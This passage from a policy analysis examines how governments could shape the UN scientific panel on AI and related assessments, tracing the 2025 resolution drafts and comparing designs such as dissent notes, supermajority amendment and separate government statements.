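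### Citation and influence

The UN panel's report cites the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report on the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must decide about AI before good evidence exists or risk acting too late. It also cites that edition for the claim that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. When Britain asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the AI Safety Report, Ressa replied that the members had "relied upon" its synthesis of impacts and risks.

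The idea passed from the AI Safety Report into the UN panel's summary, and then into both co-chairs' answers to reporters. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so this shows that his two groups share sources and ideas, but not that a government changed its mind. Readers who count two UN-backed or government-backed reports as two independent judgements could also think the idea is better supported than it is.

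Governments may also take up a report's findings at summits. According to the UK government's page for the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the full report came out before the AI Action Summit in France in 2025. France's delegate told the Assembly in June 2026 that the summit had affirmed the importance of a shared scientific understanding of AI. Publishing before a summit puts a report in front of ministers, and praising shared science supports the general idea of an assessment, but neither shows that ministers used a particular finding.

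Even if a law cites one of the reports, the report may have had little influence on it. The UN panel describes an existing EU requirement for providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and cites the European Commission's draft guidance on it. If another government later adopts a similar requirement and cites the panel in the preamble, it might have copied the EU and added the citation to make the law look scientific. To show influence, a researcher would need evidence that officials read the finding before they settled the policy and that it changed their choice.

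The summary can also influence officials who never cite it. Interviews with officials and early drafts of laws would help to find such cases. If delegates at the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027, argue over the panel's figures on computing power, as climate negotiators once argued over the Bali Box, that would be stronger evidence of influence than a polite reference in the closing text.

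## Designs between the two: proposals and the 2025 UN negotiation

When governments agreed in September 2024 to create a UN scientific panel on AI, they left its structure to later talks. Before and during those talks, researchers proposed designs that would give governments more say than they have over the AI Safety Report but less than they have in the IPCC. Nobody has tried these designs, so the only way to test them is to work out what each participant could do under their rules. The talks are firmer evidence, because successive drafts show which kinds of control governments asked for and which they gave up.

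### Two reports instead of one

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on who should assess the risks of AI. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues drew on the workshop in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (2024) to argue that no single report could be fast, rigorous, broad and acceptable to every government. Bringing in more governments slows the work, and covering the subjects they care about gives them more to disagree over.

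They therefore recommended two reports. Scientists and governments would write one together at the UN over several years, much as they do in the IPCC. It could cover the benefits of AI as well as its risks, since many countries worry at least as much about missing the benefits as about the risks. Independent academics would control the text of the other, which would appear at least once a year and deal only with the risks of the most advanced systems. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would have little other say. Pouget and colleagues thought this independence would help most with forecasts and other uncertain findings, which governments could easily politicise.

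They also warned against tying the reports together too closely. If the independent authors had to wait for the UN, they might publish late and could come under pressure to match the governments' conclusions. The UN could formally request the independent report as a source but should not rely on it alone, because governments that felt excluded might then reject the UN's report as well.

The plan's main weakness is timing. Governments might spend four years agreeing on a sentence about AI systems while the independent authors revised it three times. A government could also cite whichever report suited it.

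The UN did almost the opposite, creating a panel of experts that reports every year and no report that governments write or approve. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led UN report might dilute the content on risk and still gain little legitimacy from the UN's broad membership. There is little sign of dilution so far, since critics at Umeå University complained that the panel gave catastrophic risk too much attention. The panel's legitimacy is harder to judge until a powerful government has to respond to a finding it strongly dislikes.

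### Forty states and a two-thirds vote

Robert Trager, one of the main contributors to the 2024 paper, later helped design a single body that would give both experts and governments some control. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) published the design in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* in April 2025, while governments were negotiating the zero draft, the UN's first draft resolution.

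Under the proposal, an Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people with no current ties to industry or government would write an annual report. The committee would have to reach consensus, which should be easier because the report would normally include every credible position. An Advisory Council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms, would then review the text. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the wording would require a two-thirds vote. The council would try to approve the finished report by consensus and, if that failed, could approve it by two-thirds.

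Two-thirds of 40 is 26.7, so a proposal needs 27 votes to pass and 14 states can defeat it.

| States acting together | What they can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Add a footnote of dissent |
| 14 | Defeat any amendment, or withhold approval of the whole report |
| 27 | Change a sentence against the experts' wishes, or approve the report over the objections of the other 13 |

These numbers apply if abstaining has the same effect as voting against. If only votes for and against counted and ten states abstained, 20 states could change a sentence and 11 could block the change.

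The experts' text is the default, so a sentence stays as it is unless 27 states vote to change it. Suppose the report contains the invented sentence used earlier, "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." A government that preferred "need further development" would have to get 26 other states to vote for the change or settle for a footnote. In the IPCC, it could hold out for the change alone.

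The final vote weakens that protection. Fourteen states that cannot win an amendment can still threaten to reject the whole report. Some of the other 26 may then vote for a softer sentence to save the rest of the text, and 13 of their votes would be enough. If they refuse, the council can deadlock, with 14 states rejecting the report over the original sentence and 14 others blocking any change to it. The proposal has no rule for this case. The experts could publish their text without approval, as UNEP did after the talks in Nairobi failed. If the rules guaranteed this in advance, the threat to reject the report would be much weaker.

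Morse and colleagues chose voting over consensus mainly for speed. With a new report due every year, they wanted governments to be able to intervene "on topics of broad concern" without delaying everything else. They also expected a report with governments' support to get more publicity and influence on policy. They compare the footnotes to treaty reservations, which let a state join a treaty while objecting to particular paragraphs. The comparison is loose, because a reservation can change a state's legal obligations, while a footnote only records a government's disagreement.

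They also point out that the General Assembly and the International Atomic Energy Agency decide important matters by a two-thirds majority. But these bodies mostly vote on what to do. A council that votes on a finding can change the report's description of a risk without new evidence.

A large bloc could use the amendment rule to rewrite findings, depending on how the Assembly distributed the council's seats. The Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries, has 134 of the Assembly's 193 members. With the same share of the council, it would hold about 28 seats, enough to change any sentence over the objections of the other 12 states. If the UN's five regional groups had eight seats each, Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean would hold 24, three short of the number needed to amend. Morse and colleagues suggest reserving three or four seats for each region and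 filling the rest by general election, which could produce either result. Members of such a large bloc will often disagree, as India and Uruguay did in June 2026 over whether the UN AI panel should recommend policies, but they could still unite behind an amendment on a subject such as who benefits from AI.

The proposal also lacks the IPCC's requirement that a summary be consistent with the chapters, so 27 states on the council could overrule the experts without showing that the new wording fitted the evidence. Four expert working groups would publish their own reports twice a year, and shorter ones on urgent topics, without the council's approval. This would give readers a partial safeguard, because a journalist could compare an amended sentence with these reports, though probably few would.

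### What governments asked for and what they accepted

Early in the talks, developing countries asked for much more control than Morse and colleagues would have given them. The G77 wanted "a governance model akin to the IPCC", with a plenary of government representatives. In its last comments before the zero draft, it again supported such a plenary, with independent scientists in the working groups.

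Tony Oweke, who negotiated for this bloc, describes a more modest position in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He recalls that it sought only more involvement in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" between governments and the panel, which the Global North "fervently opposed". The bloc may have lowered its demands during the talks, or Oweke may be making them sound milder than they were. His account of the richer countries' position is also that of an opposing negotiator. He adds that governments on both sides readily agreed to protect the panel from large technology companies.

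The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, who co-facilitated the talks, favoured experts from the start. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the first consultations, described a panel of independent experts and included no step for governments to approve a report. The table shows how each draft handled government approval and the choice of experts.

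| Text | Date in 2025 | What governments could do about the reports | How the panel would get its experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 19 March | Elect a 40-member Advisory Committee to contribute to them | Secretary-General appoints a 20-member Expert Committee; Assembly elects the Advisory Committee |
| Revision 1 | 15 May | Discuss the panel's work and give it input in a new Plenary on AI, which would meet twice a year | A committee chooses all 40 members; the Plenary elects half of the committee and the Secretary-General appoints the rest |
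| Revision 2 | 4 June | Give views once a year in the General Assembly | Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" of 40; Assembly appoints them |
| Revision 3 | 24 June | Give views up to twice a year | As before, but without the word "closed" and with at most two members of one nationality |
| Revision 4 | 17 July | Give views to the panel's co-chairs up to twice a year | As before, but without the reference to governments' nominations; the limit of two applies to affiliation instead of nationality |
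| Adopted resolution | 26 August | As in revision 4 | Reference to governments' nominations restored; limit of two for both nationality and affiliation |

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced the zero draft paragraph by paragraph in its response. Under that draft, the Expert Committee would have overseen everything the panel published. The Advisory Committee would have had 40 members, twice as many as the Expert Committee, with seats divided equally among the regions, but its members would have served in a personal capacity. Governments could therefore have chosen most of the contributors without being able to instruct them. Morse and colleagues proposed replacing these 40 individuals with 40 states, a much bigger change than the similar names suggest.

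After five rounds of discussion, the co-facilitators moved towards the developing countries' position. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary from a civil society project on digital policy, describes the Plenary on AI that they added in revision 1. The Plenary gave governments as a group the most influence over the panel's work that they had in any draft, but it would only have provided input, and the summary mentions no power to amend or approve a report.

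The Plenary stayed in the draft for less than three weeks. According to the timetable on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page, governments discussed revision 1 three times in late May, and the co-facilitators issued revision 2 on 4 June. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that they removed the Plenary and added the word "non-prescriptive" and a commitment to scientific independence. They also dropped a provision for the Global Dialogue's co-chairs to pass participants' suggestions to the panel. The covering letter (United Nations, 2025) describes the new text as a mixture of governments' edits and "bridging proposals", but on the Plenary the richer countries got what they wanted.

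Later that month, Global Partners Digital (2025), an advocacy organisation, reported that the G77 and China could not support the current draft. The bloc stressed the primacy of governments in AI governance and wanted more help for developing countries to make their own AI policies. In revision 3, the co-facilitators allowed governments a second yearly exchange with the panel and added long passages on helping developing countries build skills and computing capacity. The bloc therefore seems to have gained more practical support than control over the reports.

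On 17 July the two co-facilitators, Ambassadors Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), circulated revision 4 as the "final draft" under a silence procedure, under which it would count as agreed unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. At least one government probably objected, because the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025) came with a fifth revision dated 1 August. The adopted text restored a request missing from revision 4, that the Secretary-General give "due consideration to nominations from Member States", so governments evidently still wanted a say in who wrote the report even though they could not edit it.

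The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. This is good evidence that governments were willing to accept author control, but weaker evidence that they preferred it. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution out of political expediency. Developing countries may also have accepted the text because the Assembly can reconsider the arrangement in 2027.

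### Four ways to involve governments

The table compares four intermediate designs. The delays are rough estimates based on the schedules of existing bodies and on the Oxford Martin proposal.

| Design | Who can block what | Likely delay | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment without veto | Nobody can block a sentence or the report | About eight weeks for each round | Authors ignore good comments, and governments feel no commitment to the text |
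| Dissent notes | Nobody can block anything, but one government can attach an objection | A few weeks | Notes make well-supported findings look doubtful |
| Supermajority amendment, with 40 states | 14 states can defeat a change or withhold approval of the report | One council meeting, or about four months more if approval fails | A bloc rewrites a finding, or a minority trades its approval for softer wording |
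| Authors' report, then a separate government statement | Governments can block their own statement but not the report | None for the report; months for the statement | The statement is empty or never appears |

**Comment without veto** has a long record at the UN. Governments supply data to its scientific committee on atomic radiation, commission reports from it and review the drafts, but do not approve them. The General Assembly then acknowledges the reports in resolutions, which Pouget and colleagues think makes the reports more legitimate. They doubt that this would work as well for AI, because radiation science changes slowly, the committee avoids discussing the economic benefits of nuclear technology, and it has only 31 member countries.

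The government-nominated advisers to the AI Safety Report have a similar role, but governments have no right to see the UN AI panel's drafts. If the panel had given governments the eight weeks that the IPCC allows for each round, its first report would have taken about 25 weeks instead of 17. The extra weeks would be worthwhile only if the panel took the comments seriously. Requiring it to publish each comment with a reply would help, and would also show outsiders which governments asked for which changes.

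**Dissent notes** have appeared in at least one AI assessment. Pouget and colleagues report that Ireland's representative on the Expert Advisory Panel added a note to the interim AI Safety Report, expressing concern that its "general tone" was "excessively negative". Unlike Tuvalu's footnote in the IPCC's 2007 mitigation summary, Ireland's note does not identify a disputed sentence, so readers cannot check it against the evidence. A new body could require every note to name the disputed sentence and cite evidence against it.

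It could also limit how many footnotes each government may add. If 40 states added three each, a short summary would carry 120, and readers could easily conclude that nothing in it was settled. Saudi Arabia gave way in Madrid to avoid a footnote, but governments would have less reason to do that if dissent were routine and embarrassed nobody.

**Supermajority amendment** removes a single government's power to veto the summary. Under this rule, the four governments named as opposing language on fossil fuels in Nairobi could have added footnotes but could not have stopped the others from approving the summary. But a government that loses a vote has not agreed to the result, so Morse and colleagues' argument about buy-in applies mainly to governments that win the vote. The United States requested the recorded vote on the UN AI panel's members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly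 Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, and losing that vote gave it no new reason to use the panel's reports.

Two changes would make this design safer for the authors. The council could vote on amendments but not on the report as a whole, so that 14 states could no longer block it. It could also print the experts' original sentence beside any amended one. Governments would have to defend the change in public, although some might then value the right to amend much less.

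**A separate government statement** protects the authors' text best, because governments negotiate a different document. It needs less work than the two reports that Pouget and colleagues recommended, since governments would respond to an assessment instead of helping to write another. It would be hard to get them to say anything specific about the findings, which they avoided doing in Katowice.

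The 2025 drafts suggest that governments would be just as cautious about AI. In revision 3, the co-facilitators planned a General Assembly resolution on AI governance that would take the Global Dialogue into account. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls this plan a contentious point. Revision 4 replaced the resolution with a negotiated declaration, and the adopted text kept only consultations on "common understandings" about priorities. Some businesses also preferred to avoid a negotiated text. The ICC supported a non-binding Dialogue so that participants would not be "drawn into negotiations over wording".

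To be useful, a government statement would have to respond to the findings one by one. Each government could say whether it accepted a finding, disputed it or had not assessed it, and give its reasons for any dispute. This would not require consensus, so no government could stop another from answering. Many governments, especially those with few AI specialists, would probably leave most answers blank, but a blank would at least not be mistaken for agreement.

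Comments, dissent notes and a separate statement can be combined, because none of them lets a government change the authors' text. The UN AI panel writes its own rules of procedure, so it could probably invite written comments and publish its replies without a new resolution. A formal right for governments to attach dissent notes, or a duty to respond to findings, would be harder to introduce. The Assembly's first scheduled chance to consider either is the 2027 review, when governments that still want a plenary can ask for one again.
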